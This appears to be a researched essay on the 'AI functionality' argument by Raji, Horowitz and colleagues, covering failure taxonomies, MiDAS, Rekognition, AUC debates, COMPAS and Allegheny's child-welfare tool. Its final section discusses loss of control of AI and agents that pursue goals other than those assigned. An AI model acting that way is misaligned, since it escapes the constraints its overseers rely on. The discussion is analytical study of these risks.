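# Aaron Horowitz and co-authors on whether AI works, and how that question bears on fairness, capability and consumer protection

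## The argument that AI policy wrongly assumes AI works

Aaron Horowitz is a data analyst and a former head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization. Horowitz worked there from July 2018 to May 2024, according to The Org's profile *Aaron Horowitz*. Much of Horowitz's research from those years concerns statistical tools that government agencies use to score people for risk. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, including Horowitz, examined one such tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare agency used a score from 0 to 20 to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate.

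In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), Horowitz and three co-authors asked more generally whether the AI products that companies sell and governments deploy work at all. They call this functionality, meaning roughly whether a system does the job it is sold or deployed to do. The paper opens with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work," and they argue that AI's promoters and many of its critics assume without examination that these systems do. Horowitz's co-authors were Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of California, Berkeley, I. Elizabeth Kumar, then at Brown University, and Andrew Selbst, then at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles.

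### From sales claims to policy

Raji and colleagues find it more surprising that people who warn about AI repeat vendors' inflated claims than that vendors make them. They call this "criti-hype", a term they take from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. It means criticism that depends on inflated claims about a technology and helps to spread them. Vinsel's example is the disinformation researcher who accepts that recommendation algorithms can steer what people buy and how they vote, when in Vinsel's view the algorithms can do little of either. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for profiling voters, but critics who describe its product as mind control help to advertise something that turned out to be "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

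Vinsel calls the resulting fears "wishful worries," which can come true only once the technology works, or works too well. Vinsel returned to the complaint in 2024. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes it as a complaint that critical scholars of technology keep choosing to study the latest hyped invention, which few people yet use, instead of technologies that are hurting people now.

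Raji and colleagues call the premise that AI works the functionality assumption, and they look for it across AI policy. Much of their evidence is what policy documents leave out. Few of the AI ethics guidelines reviewed by Anna Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised, and only one proposed making sure that AI meets the public's expectations. Guidelines on preventing harm dealt mostly with bad actors misusing products that work. Guidelines on trust focused on how to get the public to trust AI, which presumes that AI deserves it. The US standards agency NIST defined trustworthiness largely by how willing people are to use a system, and drew on engineering standards for dependability but left out their concepts of systematic failure and dangerous condition.

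During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, governments came under pressure to relax oversight of data sharing so that more people could build AI tools against the disease. Commentators raised concerns about privacy, security and discrimination, but for some time nobody tested whether the tools worked, and later reviews found them unsuitable for clinical use. Raji and colleagues find the same assumption that AI works in proposals to give people explanations of automated decisions (advice on how to get a better score is useless if the score is meaningless), in research on fairness, and in warnings about humans losing control of AI.

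They allow for exceptions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical software, which put heavy weight on performance, and the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which required checks before a product reached the market. Their criticism is therefore that AI policy puts too little emphasis on performance. A guideline on bias that leaves out performance is also weaker evidence for this than an explicit statement would be, since its drafters may have expected buyers, contracts or other rules to deal with it. The COVID-19 case is more persuasive than the guidelines because neglecting performance had a visible result.

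Raji and colleagues argue that the first question about a product should be whether it works. People can weigh the benefits of a working product against its costs, but a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh and "does not deserve its spot on the market." They add that whether a product works is often easier to settle by measurement than a dispute about values, and that existing law has remedies for products that fail.

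The argument is most straightforward when a product has no benefit at all. Most products work some of the time, and their errors are among the harms to weigh against their benefits, so whether they work becomes part of that weighing rather than a question to settle first. Raji and colleagues partly concede this when they write that notions of accuracy differ between stakeholders and can be contested. For a product that partly works, their argument justifies demanding evidence before deployment, but it does not by itself settle whether the product should be deployed.

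### What counts as working

Evidence that a product works has to be judged against a standard. Raji and colleagues consider three and find each inadequate. The first, a dictionary definition, is fitness for intended use. They write that this is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible, and no one could repair a product to make it do the impossible. The second is that the product lives up to the vendor's claims, but a vendor can choose specifications that are too weak for the buyer's problem and then meet them. The third, meeting stakeholders' expectations, is too broad. People expect a product to respect their privacy and treat them fairly, so this definition would turn every ethical complaint about AI into a complaint that it does not work, and Raji and colleagues want to distinguish between the two.

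Engineers define failure more precisely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform within specified limits. But somebody still has to decide what the function is and where the limits lie. If the vendor decides, this definition becomes the same as the second one above.

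Raji and colleagues collect ways in which AI products fail instead of defining what it means for AI to work. They relied partly on the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet of incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped to fill. From more than 800 entries, they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They concentrated on faults in the system itself and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure. They then divided the cases among themselves, tagged each with a cause of failure, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. After that, they picked well-known cases from the press and the academic literature to illustrate the categories. The taxonomy does not include counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 283 cases fall into each category.

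### Four families of failure

The first family is impossible tasks, which no system could do however well it was built. Some are conceptually impossible because nothing connects the data to the thing predicted. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias", and a coalition of critics replied that the only link between faces and criminality is the biased category of "criminality" itself. Other tasks are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist. Predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, but police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. A task can also be practically impossible in one place but not in another. Raji and colleagues blame the fragmented, billing-centred records of US healthcare for part of IBM's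 trouble with its cancer software, which learned from synthetic patients instead of real ones and gave "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice. They are cautious about this family because arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral claims and may need support from more ordinary evidence of failure.

Engineering failures come from developers' choices, and the taxonomy divides them into bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Its example of bad design is a British case from 2015, in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams on behalf of visa holders. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. Raji and colleagues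 think the design favoured catching cheats over protecting the innocent, though they admit they cannot be sure the model was tuned that way.

Their example of an implementation failure is firmer. Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of the records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and they built the formula on the rest. The simplest example of missing safety features is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand. Its maker, Nest Labs, found in testing that the sensor could switch the alarm off by accident, and recalled the product in 2014.

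The third family of failures appears only after deployment, under conditions the developers did not test. Some of these systems lack robustness, as when Google's search engine, using a language model, answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. Others fail under deliberate attack, such as when 3D-printed masks fool face-detection systems. Still others fail because people use them in ways nobody planned for. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the odds of a false match.

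The last family, communication failures, concerns what people say about a product. Some claims are false. The start-up ScaleFactor, for example, sold AI bookkeeping to small businesses, but dozens of accountants in Austin and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Other products can do something useful, but their makers sell them for purposes they cannot reliably serve. Raji and colleagues put Amazon's face recognition service in this second group.

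### MiDAS and Rekognition

Two of the cases are documented well enough to test the categories. The 2022 paper opens with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, but does not assign it to a family. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The state's unemployment agency introduced it around 2013. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the eligibility an employee had claimed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days (14 on paper), it recorded by default that they had knowingly lied. Claimants who did answer could still trigger a finding of fraud by ticking certain boxes, even if they also stated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not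 establish intent, which separates fraud from error. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum, and could seize tax refunds before the agency turned to wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, received a bill for $34,475, including a penalty of $28,380.

The figure of 20,000 comes from a partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades, in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state had re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud, an error rate of 93%. Later writers have extended that rate beyond the cases reviewed. Kohl, for example, applies it to more than 60,000 determinations in *Automated Stategraft*.

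The state's full review found a lower rate. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), Michigan's Talent Investment Agency reported on 62,784 cases that had not gone to appeal. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had opened and then passed to an investigator. These come to about 44,000 reversals, twice the number in the 2022 paper.

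In the same review, the agency found that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to defraud. The agency was reporting on its own conduct and had an interest in saying so. If the finding is right, MiDAS was tolerable at finding overpayments but useless at identifying fraud, which was what triggered the penalties.

Whether that makes MiDAS a malfunctioning product depends on the definition used. The court noted that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and the software company FAST coded. A consulting firm had advised that the system should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it decide alone. According to Kohl, the vendor said the system was working as the state intended. MiDAS therefore worked by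 the standard of its specification but failed by the legal definition of fraud. The computer applied a bad rule more widely, but staff who decided cases by hand used the same logic trees, which may help explain why so many of the investigators' findings were also overturned on review.

Blix argues in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling something hype is a technical claim about what is feasible, whereas AI is also a series of political projects with their own goals. This objection fits the Michigan case well. By Kohl's account, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. An official who wanted revenue would not have considered the system broken, although the people it billed did, and some of them lost homes or went bankrupt. A state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those billed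 in January 2024, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

The dispute over Amazon's Rekognition is also about a specification, in this case a single number. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used the service to search for every member of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the test cost $12.33 and that the software matched 28 members, about one in twenty, to photographs of other people. People of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches and 20% of Congress.

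The testers had left Rekognition on its default settings, including a confidence threshold of 80%, the score above which the software reports a match. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Amazon objected that 80% was fine for pictures of hot dogs and chairs but wrong for identifying people. A spokesperson said Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud division, then recommended 99% and reported that a rerun against a collection of faces 30 times larger had produced no false matches.

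Raji and colleagues see this reply as proof of their point. They write that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, that the advice to go higher was in manuals customers did not read, and that at least one police client said it did not know the default needed changing. *About Face*, a timeline by the government watchdog group POGO, also lists a post that used 85% in an example about identifying persons of interest. On this account, the failure lay in how Amazon sold the software, so it fits the category of misrepresented capabilities.

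Neither test shows how good the software was. A stricter threshold rejects some true matches as well as false ones, and Wood's figure counts only false matches. Neither tester was neutral, since Amazon was defending a product and the ACLU, where Horowitz worked, was campaigning for a moratorium on police use of face recognition.

### Failures without a denominator

Cases like these establish that AI products can fail in many ways and that the failures can ruin people. The sample can't be used to estimate what share of AI products fail, because each of its 283 cases was included because the technology failed. The repository behind the sample also favors harm and controversy, and leaves out tools that work without trouble. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI. On its submission form, *Report an AI,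 algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases with demonstrable harm or in which secrecy contributed to a backlash.

The 2022 sample lists failures but doesn't measure how much AI products are used, so it can't give a failure rate. Aviation does have such a measure. According to the AI Incident Database, another public collection, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The 2022 sample can also understate failure, because many failures never reach a journalist. Idaho treated its Medicaid formula as a trade secret until a class action forced the state to disclose it, and an agency that nobody sues can keep its errors hidden. The true share of AI products that fail could be higher or lower than a reader of the 2022 paper would guess.

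Some of the paper's claims therefore go further than its evidence. Calling the market "saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products" is a claim about proportions. Ten kinds of failure across welfare, policing, medicine and household goods are enough to support the weaker claim that policymakers should not take functionality for granted. Only about a third of the entries in a repository devoted to trouble with AI passed the authors' two tests. They do not report how many of the rest were excluded because the technology had not failed, but some of the trouble people have with AI plainly has other causes, a point they do not discuss.

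Better evidence can be gathered for individual systems. Michigan reviewed tens of thousands of MiDAS decisions and counted the errors, so MiDAS has a known error rate, which almost no other system in the paper does. Even that rate covers only the people MiDAS accused and leaves out any fraud it missed.

Researchers still build taxonomies from failures alone. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 1,593 failure records of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, into 65 types. It improves on the 2022 method by giving counts. Among the 1,196 records from the code-sharing site GitHub, 51.7% were failures of the agent itself and 47.5% were not. These shares of failures are useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first, but a buyer who wants to know how often an agent will finish the job would also need a count of successes.

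## Fairness criticism and the prior question of whether a tool predicts anything

Research on algorithmic fairness asks whether a system's errors or benefits fall unequally on different groups. Raji and colleagues object that much of this research presumes a model is the best available, or at least useful, before any fairness constraint is applied. Researchers often measure such a model's accuracy and ask how much accuracy it must lose to treat groups more equally. The presumption holds only if the model's data and labels measure what they should. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, devised an early method that removed disparities between groups while keeping people in the same rank order, which makes sense only if the original order was right. Selbst, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had made a similar assumption in 2016 with Solon Barocas. They argued that US discrimination law would struggle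 with algorithmic bias, partly because one can often assume that decisions based on data mining are at least statistically valid.

Auditors of AI hiring tools work from the same premise. They mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's, and rarely mention whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Choosing at random from a large pool of applicants would satisfy the rule. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that vendors use bias audits as a selling point but have never, to Narayanan's knowledge, opened their products to independent audits of validity. In one of the few outside tests, a video-interview product called Retorio gave the same recording much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Narayanan calls such tools "elaborate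 random number generators". An employer who buys a tool with a clean bias audit may therefore know nothing about whether it predicts performance, although secrecy about validity does not prove that the tools fail, and one product's results are weak evidence about the others.

### Equal treatment and mostly wrong flags

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group will have the outcome that a tool tries to predict, such as a new arrest. The tool flags 70% of those 100 people and 30% of the other 900. In each group, it correctly flags 70 people and wrongly flags 270.

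| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 34% of each group, makes errors at the same rates in each and passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 1, so an audit that only compared the groups would find nothing wrong. Yet 270 of the 340 people it flags in each group, or 79%, will not have the outcome.

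The tool also has a respectable AUC ("area under the curve"), the measure that developers of risk tools most often report. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In this example the tool ranks a pair correctly when it flags only the person who has the outcome, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). It ties when it flags both or neither, which happens 42% of the time. Adding half of the ties gives an AUC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

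The tool does predict something. A flagged person has a 21% chance of the outcome, against 10% for the whole group and under 5% for unflagged people. If a school used the flags to offer tutoring, it would reach 70 of the 100 pupils who needed it, whereas a lottery for the same 340 places would reach about 34. The other 270 pupils would get tutoring they didn't need. If a court used the flags to hold people before trial, it would jail 270 people who would not have been arrested again. Whether the tool works therefore depends on how it is used, and cannot be determined from the table alone.

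Flags become less reliable as the outcome gets rarer, and Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates by how much. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the outcome whom a tool flags divided by the share of people without it whom the tool flags. In the example above, the ratio is 70% divided by 30%, or about 2.3. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 3.9, or 21%. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio must be 9 when 10% of people have the outcome and about 32 when 3% do. Pollanen puts the ratios of existing pretrial tools at between 2 and 6, and the rate of rearrest for violent felonies before trial at 2% to 5% in most US jurisdictions. At those rates and ratios, most "high risk" flags for violence would be wrong whatever the fairness metrics showed. Pollanen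 uses the 50% benchmark by analogy with the civil standard of proof and does not claim that detention law requires it.

Pollanen's model also makes it harder to treat functionality as a question that comes before fairness. Its two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but police watch one more closely, so people in it who will never offend still collect more arrests and other markers of risk. With the figures Pollanen assumes, 64% of the tool's flags are correct in the less policed group and 11% in the other. A single test of the tool's overall validity would average the two groups and miss that it works for only one of them.

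### The dispute over AUC

A risk tool can have a good AUC and still produce unreliable flags. Horowitz and others addressed this problem a year after the functionality paper, in *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023). They argued that people who defend high-stakes risk tools by citing their AUC misunderstand what the measure was meant for, and that this practice overlooks where to set the cut-off for action, how rare the outcome is, how uncertain the estimate is and how the tool treats protected groups.

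Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, accept that these problems are real but deny that AUC causes them, since any metric misleads when people use it alone. They also object that the earlier paper criticizes AUC for disagreeing with "accuracy", the share of all cases a model gets right, which has well-known faults of its own. The example above supports this objection. The tool classifies 700 of 1,000 people correctly. A tool that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly and so have higher accuracy, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

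Baker and colleagues also count it as a strength that AUC does not depend on how common the outcome is, because this lets analysts compare models across different datasets. Pollanen argues that the same property makes AUC misleading. Pollanen estimates that flags from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time when half of people have the outcome, and about 10% of the time when 3% do. Both are correct about the mathematics. The property helps a developer choose between models, but a judge deciding how far to trust a flag also needs to know how common the outcome is.

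The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Baker and colleagues agree that no AUC, such as the often-quoted 0.7, is good enough for every purpose. They also agree that AUC gives weight to cut-offs nobody would use, and they suggest calculating it over only the relevant range. They disclose that two of the five authors have worked on large commercial projects that deploy predictive analytics in education, but their technical points do not depend on trusting them. Their case for keeping AUC is the better one, but their concessions leave standing the 2023 paper's practical complaint that an agency reporting only a good AUC has not shown that its tool is fit for its use.

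One of the disputed cases concerns a broader meaning of "works". Models used in Wisconsin's public schools generally predicted students' outcomes successfully, but the help that schools gave based on those predictions was ineffective. Baker and colleagues correctly reply that this has nothing to do with the choice of metric. But a school board that had paid for the system to keep students from dropping out could reasonably say that the system had failed.

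### Crime data as a fairness benchmark

A score also depends on the records behind it. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, had wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as White ones. The data covered people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Researchers began testing new fairness methods on this data, and by 2019 it was perhaps the most widely used in the field, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019).

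*It's COMPASlicated* (2021), which Horowitz wrote with Bao, Zhou and five others, argued that COMPAS and similar pretrial datasets are poorly suited to this purpose. The outcome in such data is usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Arrest records, and the criminal histories that go into the scores, have the same bias that undermines predictive policing. Race is often recorded as an official observed it rather than as the person reported it. A method that equalizes errors in predicting arrests on these data could still leave errors in predicting crime unequal. The paper concludes that work using these datasets can support only limited claims about real-world outcomes.

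The 2019 paper had already found a simpler error. ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did, so it kept too many reoffenders and inflated the reoffending rate. This made flags look correct more often than they were. It does not by itself change the false positive rate behind ProPublica's headline, because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend. Researchers had been using the data for about three years, apparently without examining closely how ProPublica had processed it. That is good evidence for the charge that fairness researchers neglected validity, at least for their favorite dataset.

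Later researchers accepted much of the criticism but did not abandon the COMPAS data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but finds several limits to its continued use as a benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists the objections and agrees with them, but still reports results on COMPAS because its method improves on one that others had demonstrated on the same data. That is a defensible reason to use the data when comparing two algorithms, though it would not support advice to a court.

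### The Allegheny audit and the replies to it

The 2023 audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool examined similar questions about a system in daily use. Call screeners use the tool only for reports of neglect, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. The tool estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years, and sorts children into 20 score bands, each holding 5% of the cases in the developers' test data. Screeners see one result per household, based on the child with the highest score. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default.

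The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* describes the audit by Gerchick, Horowitz and others. The county gave the team de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, the weights of the model in use in July 2021, and three months of live data. The team recalculated the results using different ways of combining children's scores and retrained the model without certain groups of variables.

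Under the household rule, the tool would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap. The tool would still pass the four-fifths rule, if that rule applied outside hiring, because 67% of Black households and 80% of others avoid the label, a ratio of 0.84. The county used the tool household by household, but the developers had reported its performance child by child, which often gave the most flattering results.

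Retraining the model without some contested variables barely changed its AUC. Removing records from the juvenile probation system lowered it from 0.739 to 0.737. Such records appeared in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of other referrals, and leaving them out would have reduced the share of families with these records who were labeled high risk by over 10%. Dropping every variable that recorded whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits also gave an AUC of 0.737. The audit concludes that including such variables was a policy choice, not a technical necessity.

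An AUC of 0.739 means the tool ranks children considerably better than chance. The team declined to judge whether the tool was accurate or fair, because it predicts the agency's own future decisions, and its scores can influence those decisions by determining whom the agency investigates. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a model measures what it is supposed to measure. Removal from home may be a poor stand-in for danger to a child. The county replies that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, which rules out a direct influence on removals but not an influence through the choice of whom to investigate.

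The auditors had twice asked the county for comment before publication and received none. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended the tool in April 2024 in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which does not cite the audit. The department wrote that before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. It concluded that the tool had improved decisions and was "reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". Much of its evidence on race came from a 2023 draft of a study by three researchers, two of whom had built the tool for the county.

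The final version, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compares 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. Before the tool, screeners sent referrals involving Black children for investigation 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk referrals. Across all referrals, the gap narrowed sharply in the first year and later widened, but the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted.

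To study removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them regardless of score. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. The county's review had reported a 73% fall, taken from the draft, but that figure covered only removals among investigated families. Mistakes also became less common by the study's measures. The share of referrals that screeners turned away and that ended in a removal within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children.

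These results are compatible with the audit's. The audit compares how the tool labels different households, while the study compares screeners' decisions before and after they had the tool. The tool's labels can be unequal and still replace human judgments that were more unequal. Rittenhouse and colleagues make a similar reply to earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that screeners had reduced the racial disparities that always following the score would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that nobody designed the tool to run without screeners, so the relevant comparison is with screeners who lack it.

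The study leaves open what the tool measures, because it too treats a removal as proof of maltreatment. Its authors acknowledge that removal decisions can be wrong but think it unlikely that the tool changed how often they are. Better evidence on this point comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers randomized access to a similar tool and found that it reduced the number of children hospitalized for injuries, an outcome that a child welfare agency does not decide. However, the trial tested a different tool in a different setting, where only 4% of the children involved were Black.

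### Unjust tools that work and failing tools that serve their owners

Proof that a tool predicts well would not show that anyone should use it. Narayanan imagines a version of COMPAS with no racial disparity and asks whether using it would be just. Some critics hold that jailing people for what they might do fails to respect them as responsible agents, an objection that applies however accurate the predictions are. Hiring tools can also demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work such as retail and call centers, so the harm falls mainly on poorer people. Fairness measures applied to one system at a time do not detect this unequal harm.

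A tool can also fail at its stated purpose and still be useful to its owner, as MiDAS was to Michigan's penalty fund. Blix and co-author Ingeborg Glimmer argue this about surveillance. Their main example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program, which uses AI to find and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy. They expect it to flag the wrong people. But if officials want more deportations and less dissent, they need to reach many people, not necessarily the right ones, and people who can't predict whom the system will flag have more reason to keep quiet. Blix and Glimmer cite the case of Mahmoud Khalil, whom agents came to arrest over a canceled student visa and arrested anyway after learning he was a permanent resident.

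The argument depends on what officials want, which Blix and Glimmer infer from their conduct. Refusing to correct an error shows that officials are indifferent to it, but is weaker evidence that they intended it. Still, the example shows a limit of the functionality argument, since better accuracy would not satisfy people who object to the program itself. Evidence of error is still useful to those people, because a government that says it is looking for particular individuals has to defend the program on that basis, whatever its motives.

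Raji and colleagues claim only that functionality is "a necessary first step" toward protecting people, and they argue that examining it makes other legal claims easier to win. Disparate impact law covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. Under that law, they write, a tool must predict the desired outcome adequately before anyone asks whether it is too discriminatory, so an employer whose tool measures the wrong thing could lose at that stage. Due process forbids arbitrary decisions, and a tool that does not work cannot provide a sound basis for a decision.

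These advantages do not cover every case. The tool in the worked example gives nobody a disparate impact claim, however often it is wrong, because its effects on the two groups are the same. Due process restrains only governments, so it would not stop a private employer from screening applicants with a random number generator. Allegheny's tool beats chance by a wide margin, so a court would be unlikely to call its scores arbitrary on statistical grounds alone. Its critics have to argue about which records the county should use, what outcome the tool should predict and how the tool should treat a household with several children. The ACLU audit concentrates on questions of this kind.

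## Whether AI must work before it can be dangerous

In their 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues say that fairness researchers often assume a tool predicts something, and that people who fear AI will become too capable make a similar assumption. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all." They call the fear of humans losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature" and write that it is uncontroversial to say such an event is far off. Much of this fear is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Raji and colleagues reply that this worry assumes the industry can make systems carry out any clearly stated objective, so that what remains is mainly the difficulty of choosing a good one.

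Horowitz and his co-authors are milder about misuse. They list malicious actors spreading realistic falsehoods with language models among several "credible threats", but they object that people who warn of it tend to dismiss the models' limitations and neglect the more mundane hazard of a company releasing a system that doesn't work. A government could fully accept that objection and still prepare for misuse. They go further on loss of control, forecasting that the danger is remote and arguing that, as a matter of logic, AI must work before it can be dangerous in this way. Only the forecast depends on the date, so it could have been reasonable in 2022 and wrong a few years later.

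### Able to act, or acting as intended

Most of the evidence in the 2022 paper concerns systems other than large language models. Its 283 cases end in 2021, and the prominent ones involve fraud detection, face recognition and benefit formulas. The errors of MiDAS, a set of if-then rules, have no bearing on whether a large language model can write working code, and nobody in 2022 could have used Rekognition's false matches to predict what such models would do in 2026. The cases do give a reason to distrust companies' claims about their products, including claims that a product is dangerously powerful. That is a reason to test each system, but one system's failure does not show that a different one is weak.

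The logical claim depends on what "works" means. A system can work in the sense that it is able to do something difficult, such as carrying out a long plan or breaking into a computer, or in the sense that it does what its developers or users intended. A car with a powerful engine and a jammed accelerator works only in the first sense. People who fear losing control of AI have a similar failure in mind, in which a capable system does something nobody intended. Raji and colleagues are right that this requires ability, since a system able to do nothing could not escape anyone's control, but it does not require the system to work as intended.

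Misalignment counts as a functionality failure by the 2022 paper's criteria. An agent that pursues something other than its assigned goal is not fit for its intended use. It also falls short of what its users expect and, unless the vendor promised very little, of what the vendor promised. The paper's taxonomy already covers such failures, under specifications that don't suit the task and under missing safety features.

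One of the paper's examples shows that the ability needed for harm can be limited. Raji and colleagues list fatal crashes of self-driving cars from Uber and Tesla as examples of missing safety features. The Uber car failed to detect a pedestrian and the Tesla failed to detect a truck. US investigators blamed a lack of safeguards, such as an alert when the driver's hands leave the wheel. Cars that could not drive themselves at all would not have caused these crashes, and neither would cars that drove perfectly. The cars that crashed drove well enough for people to let them onto the road.

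Their picture of alignment research is also only partly accurate. It fits the fear that a machine will carry out a badly worded goal to the letter, which assumes that developers can make machines carry out goals. But other researchers worry that developers can't reliably do this. These researchers' criticism of the industry is much the same as the 2022 paper's, though they draw different conclusions about what could go wrong.

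### Where the two concerns met in 2024

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) makes the case for worrying about control early. Yoshua Bengio chaired this interim report, to which 75 experts contributed after an international summit at Bletchley Park, and Raji was in the writing group. The report defines loss of control as a future in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents", even when they are clearly causing harm. Among the possible causes, it lists pressure to delegate decisions to AI and "limitations of existing techniques used to influence the behaviours" of these systems. Because it attributes the danger partly to the industry's inability to control its systems, this account is close to the reverse of the premise that Raji and colleagues had attributed to people who worry about alignment.

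The interim report agreed with the 2022 paper on timing. According to the report, experts broadly agreed that the general-purpose systems known in May 2024 were too limited to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Some thought a future loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report did not conclude that concern was premature. It warned that if the risk turned out to be large, resolving it could require fundamental technical progress, and that nobody knew whether this would take "many years of preparatory work". This is a good answer to the charge that concern is premature, since people who wait for a danger to arrive may have no time left to prepare. It does not settle how to divide money and attention between that danger and the harm faulty products were already doing to people, which was the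 2022 paper's main concern.

Bengio and the other contributors also reprinted the 2022 taxonomy in a section on product functionality. They grouped that section with those on bias and loss of control under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", and covered malicious use elsewhere. They thus treat both an uncontrollable agent and a faulty product as malfunctions, which follows from the intended-use meaning of "works".

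They narrowed the idea of functionality in the process. In the interim report, functionality issues arise from confusion or misinformation about what a system can do. The 2022 paper also covered products that are faulty regardless of what people believe about them, such as Idaho's benefit formula, which was based on bad data. The narrower idea suits general-purpose AI, whose uses are hard to list in advance. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers trusted that result enough to use the model in their practice. Researchers who changed the test settings, or compared the model only with people who had passed on their first attempt, found substantially lower rankings. Some of the lawyers faced severe professional consequences for errors such as inaccurate citations.

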